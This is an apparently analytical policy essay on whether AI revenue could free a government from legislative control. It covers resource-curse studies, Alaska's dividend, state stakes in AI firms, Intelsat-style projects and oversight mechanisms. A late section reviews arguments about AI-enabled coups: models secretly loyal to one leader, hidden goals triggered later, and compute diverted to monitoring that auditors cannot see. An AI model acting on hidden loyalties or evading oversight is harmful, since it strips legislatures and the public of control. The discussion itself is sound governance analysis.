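In a well-known 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with themselves over time, using data from 1800 to 2006. Among 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals, democracy seemed to fall in only eight as resource income rose, and to rise in 19. The other 26 showed no clear pattern. They also found no harm to democracy from oil in a calculation covering 163 countries.

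Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalyzed the same data in *The big oil change*. They point out that countries produced almost no oil for most of those two centuries. In 1949, only four countries produced as much as $100 worth per person. Foreign companies also kept much of the rent until the 1970s, when governments took over their oil fields. Bernard Mommer estimates that governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

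They also object that Haber and Menaldo had no control group. Many oil countries became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but countries without oil moved much further toward democracy. From 1940 to 1980 the two groups became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980 the countries without oil did so more than twice as often, or five times as often if only countries producing at least $500 worth of oil per person count as oil countries.

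This is a good reply, and Andersen and Ross accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s. The size of the effect is less impressive. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the effect starts in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it starts in 1984. The estimate should be treated with caution because it varies so much with the starting date. Andersen and Ross also say they cannot prove that nationalisation caused the change, because the records of who took control, and when, are too poor.

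Later work has not settled whether resource income weakens democracy. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) found that countries that discovered resources after 1950 became richer and better educated and had lower infant mortality, but that their democratic institutions weakened. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) compared 12 countries that had an oil shock with weighted combinations of similar countries that did not. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already strongly democratic did not.

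*Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) found that oil had no robust long-run effect on three measures of democracy. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021), a survey, reports substantial evidence against a political resource curse and large differences between regions.

Oil income probably helps existing autocracies survive once the state itself collects it. There is much less evidence that it turns established democracies into autocracies, though Venezuela may be an exception. This is fairly reassuring about AI income in the United States, but not in China.

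### Alaska's annual argument

Alaska's government has relied largely on oil revenue since the pipeline from Prudhoe Bay opened in 1977. It abolished the personal income tax in 1980 and has no state sales tax. The state's politics are still contentious, and much of the dispute is over the oil money.

In 1976 Alaska's voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of mineral royalties and similar income into a Permanent Fund. The state may invest the principal but not spend it. Since 1982 it has paid part of the earnings to residents as a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person. Interfering with the dividend is politically risky. In 1999 about 83% of voters rejected a proposal to use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government.

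A formula in state law set the size of Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, so the payment looked automatic. In 2016, with oil prices low, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of it. A legislator sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court held that the fund's earnings needed an appropriation like any other state money, and that the governor could veto it.

A 2018 law limits how much the state may draw from the fund each year, at present to 5% of its average value over several years. The same draw pays for the dividend and a large part of the state's services, so in every budget a larger dividend leaves less money for services. A $1,000 dividend costs more than $600 million. In 2025 residents got $1,000 each, though the old formula would have given them nearly four times as much.

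Alaska's arrangements are quite conservative on each of the report's four questions, and they keep the legislature in charge. A state corporation holds and invests the cash. The legislature approves spending each year, subject to the governor's veto. Voters must approve general state debt. The weak point is that the governor appoints the trustees, who hire the director. In 2021 the trustees dismissed the director, Angela Rodell, who called it political retribution for resisting larger withdrawals, which the trustees denied.

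Alaska's dividend may partly replace taxes as a reason for residents to watch government spending, since they can all see what a politician's plan would cost them. It also shifts political attention towards the size of the cheque and away from how the rest of the money is spent. Alaska is only a partial test of the theory, because its residents pay federal income tax, federal courts protect their rights, and the state was a rich democracy before the pipeline opened.

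### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI could do to every advanced country what oil did to the worst-run oil states. They say governments and companies look after people because people bring in money and can threaten those in power. A government pays for schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI can do the work more cheaply, schooling no longer brings in extra tax, and people who earn nothing have little bargaining power.

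Drago and Laine expect government dependence on AI income to be worse than dependence on oil income. AI does not run out as oil does, so a government has no reason to prepare for losing the income. An oil state also still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI might replace. Their warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while Drago and Laine put oil's share at about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia.

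Drago and Laine do not claim that rents always impoverish people. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had a little over $8,000 of resource rents per head between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while Equatorial Guinea's infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to whether rulers feared a revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect anyone from a government with AI surveillance and drones, so they regard democracy as probably necessary to escape the curse.

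### Where the comparison with oil breaks down

Oil and AI can both produce income with few workers, but foreigners can buy all the oil, while many of the AI project's customers would be domestic. When a state monopoly overcharges domestic firms, the effect is much the same as taxing them, and the firms can complain to their legislators. Bates and Lien's model suggests that the firms with the best alternatives, such as a foreign or freely downloadable AI model, would get the best terms. This would give some representation to large customers, but not to voters.

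Firms also buy AI mostly to make things they can sell, and household spending is about two-thirds of the American economy. If wages collapsed, much of the demand for AI would disappear too, unless the government or the owners of AI passed some of the money on to households. Drago and Laine reply that the economy could eventually run on trade between governments, landowners, energy companies and very rich people with projects of their own. Perhaps it could, but until then a government that lived on AI income would have a selfish reason to keep its citizens able to spend.

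Income from AI does not run out the way oil does, but it lasts only while the owner keeps paying for new models and chips. A neglected AI project might lose its customers in a year or two, faster than a neglected oil field declines. The need to keep spending makes the government dependent on chip makers and power companies, but not on its citizens.

Ownership may matter more than any of these factors. Today private companies receive the income from AI and governments tax some of it, much as governments of oil-producing countries taxed private oil companies before the 1970s. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil became a danger to democracy when states took the rents for themselves. Creating a state AGI project or nationalising the AI companies would be the equivalent step.

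The part of the argument about soldiers and officials holds up best against these objections. It does not depend on public finance, because a government whose army can refuse orders has to care what people think even if nobody pays tax.

### What a government could tax

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, ask what governments could tax if machines did nearly all paid work. Suppose workers receive 60% of national income and pay 30% of their income in tax, which raises 18% of national income. If their share falls to 10%, the same rate raises 3%, and even a 100% rate could raise no more than 10%.

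At that stage Korinek and Lockwood would rely mainly on taxing consumption, which reaches everyone who spends, whether their money comes from wages, shares or benefits. This could include a tax on households' use of AI. They would not yet tax chips or robots, because that would discourage investment while human consumption was still large enough to tax.

Later, AI systems might produce most of the output and use much of it themselves, for instance to build more AI systems. Taxes on human consumption would then miss most of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to a harvest: the more society takes now, the less is left to grow. In a simple version of their model, the best annual tax rate on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4%. At that rate, a hypothetical $50 trillion of AI capital would yield $2 trillion a year in tax.

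A government can tax rents heavily at every stage without discouraging investment, because rents are by definition income beyond what the investor needed to invest. A state monopoly would collect the same rents through its prices, but if it financed itself, Congress would not vote on them each year.

Taxing AI capital would make the government something like a rentier state even if Congress fully controlled the money. Most people pay consumption tax, but few would own AI capital, so legislators would need voters' money much less and only elections would make them listen to voters. Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments prepare by investing in AI through public funds, an idea that several American politicians have taken up.

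### How much AI income would it take?

One self-funded agency would not turn a country into a rentier state. The federal government collected about $5.2 trillion in fiscal 2025. Anthropic's adjusted surplus, at the third quarter's rate, is about $10 billion a year, or 0.2% of that. Divided equally among Americans, as Alaska's dividend is among its residents, it would come to about $30 each. An agency of that size could escape control by Congress, as the Triborough authority escaped control by New York's mayors, but taxpayers would still fund the rest of the government.

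The next table keeps total revenue at $5.2 trillion and assumes that AI income replaces taxes. Only the project's surplus can replace them, since the project must spend the rest of its revenue on chips, power and staff.

| Share of federal revenue | Comparable to | Surplus needed | Sales needed at a 15% margin | Sales needed at a 50% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | Corporate tax in the average OECD country | $0.6 trillion | $4.0 trillion | $1.2 trillion |
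| 30% | Oil in Norway | $1.6 trillion | $10.4 trillion | $3.1 trillion |
| 75% | Oil in Saudi Arabia | $3.9 trillion | $26 trillion | $7.8 trillion |

The American economy produces about $30 trillion a year, so matching even Norway's share would take about 150 times Anthropic's surplus. That looks out of reach at today's margins, but it is conceivable with a monopoly, much higher margins and foreign customers.

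The theory would probably start to matter at around 30%. A surplus of $1.6 trillion would let the government abolish nearly all payroll taxes, which most workers would notice. The oil studies suggest a similar scale. Andersen and Ross's $2,618 per person, if measured in 2007 dollars, is about $4,000 in today's money, or roughly $1.4 trillion a year for the United States. Even that much oil income was associated with a fall of only 1 to 5 points on a 100-point scale.

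The US government might not cut taxes at all. It borrowed about $1.8 trillion in fiscal 2025, so AI income on Norway's scale could all go toward reducing the deficit.

AI's share of federal revenue could also rise because taxes fell. Individual income and payroll taxes brought in about $4.4 trillion in 2025. If AI halved that and a state project's surplus filled the gap, the project would supply about 42% of federal revenue, well above oil's share in Norway. The government would also have had no other easy way to replace the lost taxes.

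## Government stakes in AI companies and an Intelsat for AGI

A government can also collect AI income by owning shares in the companies that earn it. President Trump's second administration has bought stakes in dozens of companies since 2025, and in 2026 both his cabinet and Senator Bernie Sanders had plans to take shares in AI developers. Such plans would leave private managers in charge of the models, at least at first, but the income could reach the president or the public without an appropriation by Congress.

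### The Intel purchase

In August 2025 the US government agreed to buy 9.9% of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion. Congress had already appropriated the money, mostly for grants to chip factories. The administration required shares in return, without asking Congress first. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

By late October 2026 the administration had announced 43 deals involving shares or rights to buy them, at a cost of about $30 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal article. The Intel stake alone was worth about $41 billion, a paper gain of $32 billion. None of the companies the article names is a leading developer of AI models.

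The president cannot simply spend that gain. Intel suspended its dividend in 2024, so the stake brings in cash only when the government sells. Unless another law said otherwise, the proceeds would go to the Treasury under the receipts act, and Congress would have to appropriate them. Congress has much less say over the buying and selling. Analysts told the Journal that many of the deals rest on untested legal authority. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations complained that the deals have "many dealmakers and no chief investment officer".

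### Plans for shares in the AI developers

OpenAI itself suggested that the government take a stake, and has discussed giving it 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion at its valuation at the time, according to the news site SAN. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants every large American AI developer to put the same share into a fund modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund. None of his rivals had agreed to take part. The Intel deal did not need a new law, but creating this fund probably would.

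Semafor reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick disagreed in June 2026 about who should get the shares. Bessent wanted to put them into Trump Accounts, the investment accounts for children that the 2025 tax law created. Once shares are in a child's account, neither the president nor Congress can spend them, so this plan could not fund a state project. The tax law limits the accounts to funds that track a broad share index, so the government would probably have to change the law or sell the AI shares first.

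Lutnick preferred a type of sovereign wealth fund. His plan would be riskier for Congress, because a fund that kept its income and answered only to the president would resemble Venezuela's Fonden. The talks were at an early stage, and in 2025 the administration had dropped a broader plan for a sovereign wealth fund amid concerns over the national debt.

Sanders's bill would take much more. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in their own shares, and put the shares into a new sovereign wealth fund, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026). Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that the money would pay for dividends to the public, housing and other needs. SAN puts the fund at $7 trillion and says it would hold half the voting shares. That would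 end the co-founders' majority at Anthropic.

A holding of that size would still bring in little cash at first. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expects no normal dividends from AI companies for a very long time. If Anthropic paid out its entire adjusted surplus of about $10 billion a year, half of it would come to about $15 a year for each American.

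The fund could sell shares instead. If it spent 5% of its value each year, as Alaska's does, it would spend $350 billion, about $1,000 for each American and about 7% of federal revenue. But each year it would have to sell more than four times as much stock as Anthropic did in its record share sale. Congress would control the spending if the fund's income had to be appropriated, as it does in Alaska. If a permanent formula set the spending, Congress could intervene only by passing a new law.

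Sanders's bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027 unless he reintroduces it. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a “National Emergency”* mentions the bill in its report on his December speech to the Senate. TechRadar reports that he plans to revive his separate bill to ban superintelligence. A permanent ban would undermine the first bill by lowering the value of the shares the fund depends on.

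### Owner and regulator at once

Senator Angus King of Maine thinks a stake would give the government a "built-in conflict of interest" when it considered rules that might reduce the company's profits, as Chalfant (2026) reports in *Debatable*. Suppose a federal fund held half of a $2 trillion company, about what Anthropic was worth when its shares began trading. If a regulator delayed a model's release for safety testing and the share price fell by 5%, the fund would lose $50 billion. If the fund paid dividends to voters, they would complain to their legislators.

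The other objections to government stakes are about competition. Tim Kaine of Virginia said that firms without a government shareholder would expect to lose defence contracts to those with one. Mike Rounds of South Dakota worried that the government would own part of one company and then find that another had a better product. A fund that held shares in every developer would largely answer both objections, but it would worsen King's problem, because a safety rule for the whole industry would lower the value of everything the fund owned. Josh Hawley of Missouri opposed "big government owning Big Tech" but was somewhat more open to a sovereign wealth fund.

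A president can also press a company to hand over shares. When Semafor reported on the talks, the administration had just placed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and the reporter thought the controls could become a step towards public ownership. Intel gave the government a stake in return for money it needed, but an AI company might give one in return for permission to sell its models.

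### The cut of chip sales to China

In August 2025 the chip makers Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain AI chips sold to China in return for export licences. The deal looked very much like an export tax, which the Constitution forbids, and a 2018 law bans fees for export licence applications. Later that month, Nvidia told investors that the government had not published a rule to carry out the deal. China was also discouraging its companies from buying the chips, so there was little revenue to share.

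In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China a better chip, the H200, if the government got 25%. The next month he imposed a 25% import tariff on such chips, which pass through the United States for testing on their way from Taiwan to China. The revenue goes into the Treasury's general fund, so Congress decides how to spend it. But by late February 2026 Nvidia had earned nothing from selling the H200 to Chinese customers.

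The president found a way to raise money without a new tax law, but not a way to spend it. If the government licensed exports of AI models, he could try to charge developers for the licences in the same way. A state AGI project could keep those fees only if a statute allowed it.

### Who would run a national project

The Super Intelligence Force is the federal body closest to a headquarters for AI, but its job is coordination. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices competition, and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to the Associated Press. The Justice Department's separate task force recommends enforcement priorities, coordinates investigations and acts as the department's main contact with the Force, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence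 Task Force* (2026). As of December 2026, neither body was reported to be building models or selling anything. If the government bought AI shares, officials on the Force would be regulating companies that the government partly owned.

Ackerman's proposal to nationalise the AI companies would need Congress to act at the start. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to compensate the owners, and a company worth $2 trillion would cost nearly two-fifths of a year's federal revenue. Seizing the company first and settling payment later would probably fail in court, since the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. Congress would therefore probably have one good chance to set conditions before the nationalised company began funding itself from sales.

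Kim's "TVA for AI" could be cheaper because the government could build data centres without buying out any AI company. But if the project also copied the Tennessee Valley Authority's finances, Congress would have to accept a borrowing ceiling in place of annual votes on funding.

Opponents of nationalisation often argue that competition between private companies produces better technology, which is the R Street Institute's general position. They have another good argument against a state AGI project. A government that owns the only developer has to rule on its own model when that model fails a safety test, and there would be no outside rivals to show what a safer model looks like. Supporters can reply that private developers also judge their own models, and have shareholders who want sales. But today a regulator can at least stop a private developer without losing its own income.

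### State AI companies abroad

Abu Dhabi's state companies are mostly customers of the leading American developers. In November 2026 the emirate's national oil company agreed to use OpenAI's models on computers inside the country, and the state investor Mubadala agreed to use AI to analyse investments, according to The Free Press Journal's *Abu Dhabi Signs Four OpenAI Deals, Starts Pilot Toward An 'AI-Native' Government*. Both deals were with Inception42, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42. Abu Dhabi also owns shares in American AI companies through MGX, an investment firm that Mubadala and G42 founded in 2024. Any profit goes to bodies that the ruling family controls. The United Arab Emirates' national assembly is largely advisory.

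Saudi Arabia launched Humain in 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who runs the government, as chairman. China Telecom, which the state-assets regulator SASAC supervises, has trained its own large models. The Communist Party appoints the company's managers whether or not the models make money.

None of these companies is known to support itself by selling a model that competes with the best American ones. They show that a state can own AI companies without funding them through a legislature, but the states that own them already had weak legislatures or none.

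### How Intelsat paid for its satellites

Eleven countries set up Intelsat, an international organisation, in 1964, and many others later joined. It built a global satellite network and funded itself by charging for its use. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, proposes it as a model for AGI. Forethought is a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

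Intelsat's members put in capital and paid each time they used a satellite. In exchange, they got a share of the income as a return on their capital, free access to inventions and technical data, and the right to bid for contracts. A company from a member country could win a contract only if its price and quality were competitive.

The United States invested in Intelsat through COMSAT, a private company that Congress created in 1962. COMSAT raised $200 million by selling shares, so the US contribution came from investors and needed no annual appropriation. Congress had set the rules in advance, and the president appointed only three of COMSAT's 15 directors.

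From 1973, each Intelsat member's investment had to match its share of the system's use. If the members had $400 million invested, a country with 10% of the use would have $40 million in the system. If its share rose to 12%, it would pay in another $8 million, which would go to members whose shares had fallen. A country's return on capital therefore came largely from its own telephone charges, and no member could rely for long on income from the others.

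The interim agreements gave the United States 60.1% of the votes, based on its forecast telephone traffic, but passing a budget still required the support of members holding another 12.5%. After 60 days without agreement, the requirement fell to 8.5%, the combined share of Canada, Japan and Australia. The United States could then pass a budget without the Europeans, but not alone. The later agreements capped the American share at 40% and took management away from COMSAT.

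Intelsat had a near-monopoly for more than a decade, until national and regional satellites, and later fibre-optic cables, took its customers. It had to lower its prices in rich countries and, because its rules banned price discrimination, in poor countries too. After the Cold War, the United States no longer had much reason to protect Intelsat, and the organisation's members privatised it in 2001. Its income had paid for the network but could not keep the organisation public once the United States, its main owner, lost interest.

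### MacAskill's plan and its money

MacAskill set out his own version of the project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls it a work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the countries most important to chipmaking, such as the Netherlands and Japan. They would ban frontier training outside the project, contract the work to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt.

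The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders would share 15%, with each founder investing in proportion to its stake. Another 10% would go to countries that stayed out of the project but followed the rules. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Companies could buy these shares, but only countries could vote. Members would share profits in proportion to their investment.

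These sales might not raise enough to fund the project. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends hold. To raise that by selling 5% of the equity, the project would have to be worth $20 trillion. At a valuation of $4 trillion, selling the whole 23% would raise $920 billion, slightly less than the cost of one run. The founders would have to contribute most of the early money, or the project would need very large revenue of its own.

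Congress could stop the project most easily at the beginning, by refusing to fund it. If the founders alone paid for a $1 trillion training run, in proportion to their equity, the American share would be about $776 billion, or 15% of a year's federal revenue. Congress would lose this chance if a private company invested for the United States, as COMSAT did. Once the project was selling access, it could keep its profits to fund the next model without any legislature's approval. Profits paid out to the American government would go to the Treasury, where Congress would control them.

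The American executive could cut off the money at any time. The budget is not on MacAskill's list of major decisions, so it needs only a simple majority, which the United States holds alone. Its representative would presumably take instructions from the president. The plan gives the allies less power over the budget than Intelsat did in 1964, even though MacAskill designed the plan to stop any one country from controlling superintelligence.

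The allies could still block new income by refusing to approve the release of a model, a major decision that needs two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The United States and all the other founders together would hold 67% of the votes, barely enough. The leaders of every founding country would also have access to switches that shut down the project's data centres. The switches are a strong protection against misuse, but using them would be a drastic way to settle a disagreement about spending.

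A weakness in the voting rule could let the United States reach two-thirds alone. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares did not count in the total, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%. The only other check would be the requirement that the founders separately consent, which MacAskill's draft treaty omits.

### A company open to the world's investors

Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes developing AGI without a state project. In one version of his plan, a single listed American company develops AGI, and people, pension funds and governments all over the world buy its shares. Any one foreign country might hold up to a high limit, such as 20%. Shareholders fund the company, so it doesn't need money from a legislature. Anthropic already comes fairly close to this arrangement.

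The American government could still block the release of a model or shut down development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalise the company, take its profits through punitive taxes or make foreign owners sell. The company would also place many of its data centres abroad to make a seizure harder.

| | Intelsat, 1964–1973 | MacAskill's project | Bostrom's single company |
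|---|---|---|---|
| Where does the cash sit? | With COMSAT, as manager for the members | In the project, until it pays out profits | In the company's accounts |
| Who approves spending? | The members, by a majority that the United States could not reach alone | The members, by a majority that the United States has alone | The board |
| Who approves new capital? | The members | The members, in stages | The board, within its charter |
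| Who chooses the managers? | The agreements named COMSAT | Two-thirds of the votes and of the founders choose the developer | The board, which shareholders elect |

Bostrom argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He estimates that share ownership has a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, of about 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.96 for a project that all Americans owned equally. Both are very unequal, so the comparison only weakly supports his argument. His doubts about democratic control of a state project are more persuasive. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Vice-President Truman learned about it only after Roosevelt's death.

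In Bostrom's plan, the government's income comes from ordinary taxes, which Congress sets and then appropriates. The company's money never belongs to the public, so the plan creates no agency that could fund itself without a vote of Congress. But the plan includes a promise against punitive taxes. If Congress put that promise in a contract and a later Congress broke it, the damages on a $2 trillion company could run to hundreds of billions of dollars. The company would also have strong commercial reasons to keep selling a doubtful model, and a government that owned few of its shares would be freer to stop it than one that depended on its profits.

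## How an AI project differs from a utility or an oil company

An AGI project could use its product to do much of its own work, whereas the Tennessee Valley Authority cannot use electricity to replace its engineers and Nigeria's oil company could not use crude oil to do its accounting. This weakens any control that works through money, because a legislature that withholds money is usually trying to prevent the hiring it would pay for.

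### Compute as a substitute for money

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AGI authority sells $20 billion of model access a year and plans to hire 2,000 analysts to monitor political groups, at $200,000 each or $400 million in all. Congress finds out and forbids it to hire anyone for the purpose. The authority then diverts 2% of the compute that serves its customers to its own models, which do the monitoring instead. Sales fall to $19.6 billion. Spending on chips and electricity stays the same, the payroll doesn't grow, and the accounts show only slightly lower sales, which the managers can blame on competitors.

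The authority has given up the $400 million that customers would have paid for the access, but those customers presumably expected to get at least $400 million of work from it. At Anthropic's margins, the compute would cost only about $60 million. If some chips sit idle at night, the authority could use them for this work without losing any sales.

A better-drafted ban would cover monitoring by either people or models. Using the chips for it would then be illegal, but auditors find illegal spending by looking at payments, and this use would involve no separate payment.

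How far a project could go in replacing money with compute depends on how well its models replace staff. In a lecture on presidential power, *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein says that 20 people using the Pentagon's video-analysis system can now do what used to take 2,000. Video analysis is unusually well suited to automation, though, and a model can replace analysts more easily than it can replace an office that acts on their analysis. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department whose fraud-detection model flagged companies that inspectors confirmed did not exist. The department had no process for acting on the findings, so its response was slow and inconsistent.

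A legislature could require the authority to report its compute as well as its cash, and to value internal use at the price customers pay. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that outsiders can measure how much compute an AI has used even when they cannot follow its reasoning. Measuring compute would expose a project that secretly doubled its computing, but it would miss the 2%, because the electricity meter reads the same whether the chips are used to serve a bank or to monitor a protest group. To catch that, auditors would need the authority's own records of who used the chips and for what.

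### The government as customer

Congress keeps some control if defence and intelligence agencies buy from the authority, because appropriations fund their purchases. Suppose these agencies account for $8 billion of the authority's $20 billion in sales, and its surplus is $6 billion. If Congress halves their purchases, the authority loses $4 billion of income, saves about $0.6 billion on serving customers, and has $2.6 billion left for new models. It survives but can no longer grow as planned. But if the ordinary rules for sales between agencies applied, the authority could charge these agencies only its costs, so losing the sales would barely reduce its surplus.

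Congress may soon use this kind of control over military AI. The Trump administration planned to spend $1.5 trillion on defence in fiscal 2027, but the Democrat who expects to chair the House Armed Services Committee wants to limit it to $1 trillion, according to Banner and Backbone's defence-technology newsletter, *This Week in Palantalk*. The plan included nearly $54 billion for autonomous warfare, in a party-line bill that analysts expect to die when the new Congress meets.

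The president can use the same purchases to apply pressure more quickly. *The Power of Purse III Shifts in Power* (2026), a legal blog post, argues that the White House budget office now uses its apportionment of agencies' money to impose restrictions that Congress never wrote. A president who disliked the authority's safety rules could therefore hold back its largest customers' payments.

The Pentagon has already put this sort of pressure on a private supplier. In July 2025 it signed contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). Rozenshtein puts the contracts at $800 million. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to lift its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration told agencies to stop using Claude, and in March the Pentagon labelled the company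 a supply-chain risk, which also barred military contractors from using Claude. By September the Pentagon was about to finish moving its classified work to other models (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

A federal appeals court upheld the label by two votes to one on 25 September, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing. By Anthropic's own account, reported in Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company could afford to keep its policy, and did, because it had plenty of other customers, but an authority that made 40% of its sales to the military might not be able to afford the same choice.

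The executive also sets terms for how models behave. Under a White House memo, agencies must require the language models they buy to be truthful and politically neutral, and should be able to cancel a contract if the seller refuses to fix a breach. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reports that the Pentagon issued standard wording for these contract terms in October 2026. The rules may be sensible, but they come from an executive order, and a later president could issue another order demanding something else.

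### Secrecy and speed

Outsiders could estimate from public figures how much money Venezuela's Fonden had received, but they could not work out what an unreleased AI model can do from anything comparable. Rozenshtein borrows the term "double black box" from another law professor, Ashley Deeks, for this problem in national security. Classification keeps Congress from seeing the system, and members who did see it would struggle to understand how it reaches its decisions.

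*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) explains that agencies mostly control the records that oversight depends on, even without classification. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked OpenAI for a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines an order, and that the public learned of the request only because a news site sued for the documents.

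AI could also make oversight easier. Committee staff are few and busy, and *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* suggests that Congress's support agencies build AI tools to search an agency's records. An AI system's work also leaves a much fuller record than an official's does. But Congress would need access to these records, and an authority with classified customers would have good excuses to refuse it.

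The other difficulty is that a model can change a great deal within one budget cycle. Federal agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the year it covers. Rozenshtein says the compute used to train leading models has grown four to five times a year since 2010. If that continued, the authority could be training with 8 to 11 times as much compute by the start of the budget year as when it began preparing its request. The committee would be judging an outdated description of the project. Even with TVA, where Congress had a decade to notice that the forecasts were wrong, it still raised the borrowing limit.

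Reports triggered by events would suit an AI project better than yearly ones. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that the project's technical teams report every quarter, and also whenever effective compute grows by a set multiple or a model shows a dangerous ability from a set list. The reports would go to the project's board, named executive officials, and its internal risk and audit teams. The legislature is not among these recipients, so it would have to add itself to receive the reports.

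### The argument about AI-enabled coups

Chávez could dismiss 18,000 oil workers, but he lost most of Venezuela's oil output for a time. The Trump administration cut Bonneville's staff, then took some of them back for fear of blackouts. In both cases the staff had some protection because they were hard to replace. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could end this protection everywhere, including in the army.

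Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse to obey. If AI systems did these jobs and obeyed one person, that person could seize power without persuading anyone. Forethought calls such obedience singular loyalty. It fears that a president, as commander-in-chief, could openly insist on it and that a crisis would cut short debate.

Its second danger is exclusive access. The heads of a leading project might keep the strongest models for themselves on security grounds, and once models did the research, few others would need to use them. Senior figures could also steer compute to their own projects, much as the authority did with its 2%. The third danger is secret loyalty. In one of Forethought's invented scenarios, the head of a centralised American project tells his AI researchers to make every later model secretly loyal to him. The army buys robots that run on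 those models, and the robots surround the White House.

Forethought thinks a single government project would make all this more likely, because no rival would be capable enough to test its models for hidden loyalties. But it accepts that centralising could reduce other dangers, such as a careless race between companies.

Sales complicate the argument about exclusive access. A project funded by appropriations can keep its best model to itself for years, while one funded by customers has to release something. The more it depends on sales, the more people get to use and test its models. This protection is only partial, because the project could still sell last year's model and keep this year's to itself, but it is a point in favour of self-financing.

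Much of Forethought's case is reasoning about systems that did not yet exist, and Forethought says the dangers need AI far beyond what was available in April 2025. Its evidence concerns the steps in the argument other than the arrival of such AI. Researchers have trained models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, though Forethought considered this deception basic and easy to discover. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions. In a later article, Forethought cites South Korean commanders who refused orders in the 2024 crisis, which shows that human refusal matters but not that AI will replace the people who refuse. Nobody has shown that a leader could win the argument over whom military AI should obey, or that inspectors would fail to find a hidden loyalty in a model they could examine freely.

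Rozenshtein thinks existing tools are enough for a lesser version, in which a president uses AI to direct millions of officials closely. His best real example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which used a Meta model to sort employees' replies to an email offering them paid resignation. Using AI to monitor staff this way is worrying, but the staff still did the work.

### Approval before use

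*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe 2026) proposes the closest thing to an appropriation for AI itself. Congress would forbid the use of advanced AI for the executive's most easily abused functions, such as prosecutions and domestic intelligence. To use a particular system for one of them, the president would have to describe it to Congress and get a law passed. Officials who broke the ban would face penalties like those in the Antideficiency Act. This would work even for a project that never asked for money, because the president would need Congress to act before using the system for these functions.

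O'Keefe would approve testing and development in advance, since agencies need something to show Congress. This leaves a gap in the plan, because most of what an AGI project does inside its own data centres could count as development. The president could also veto the first law, and Rozenshtein finds it very hard to imagine a majority large enough to override him.

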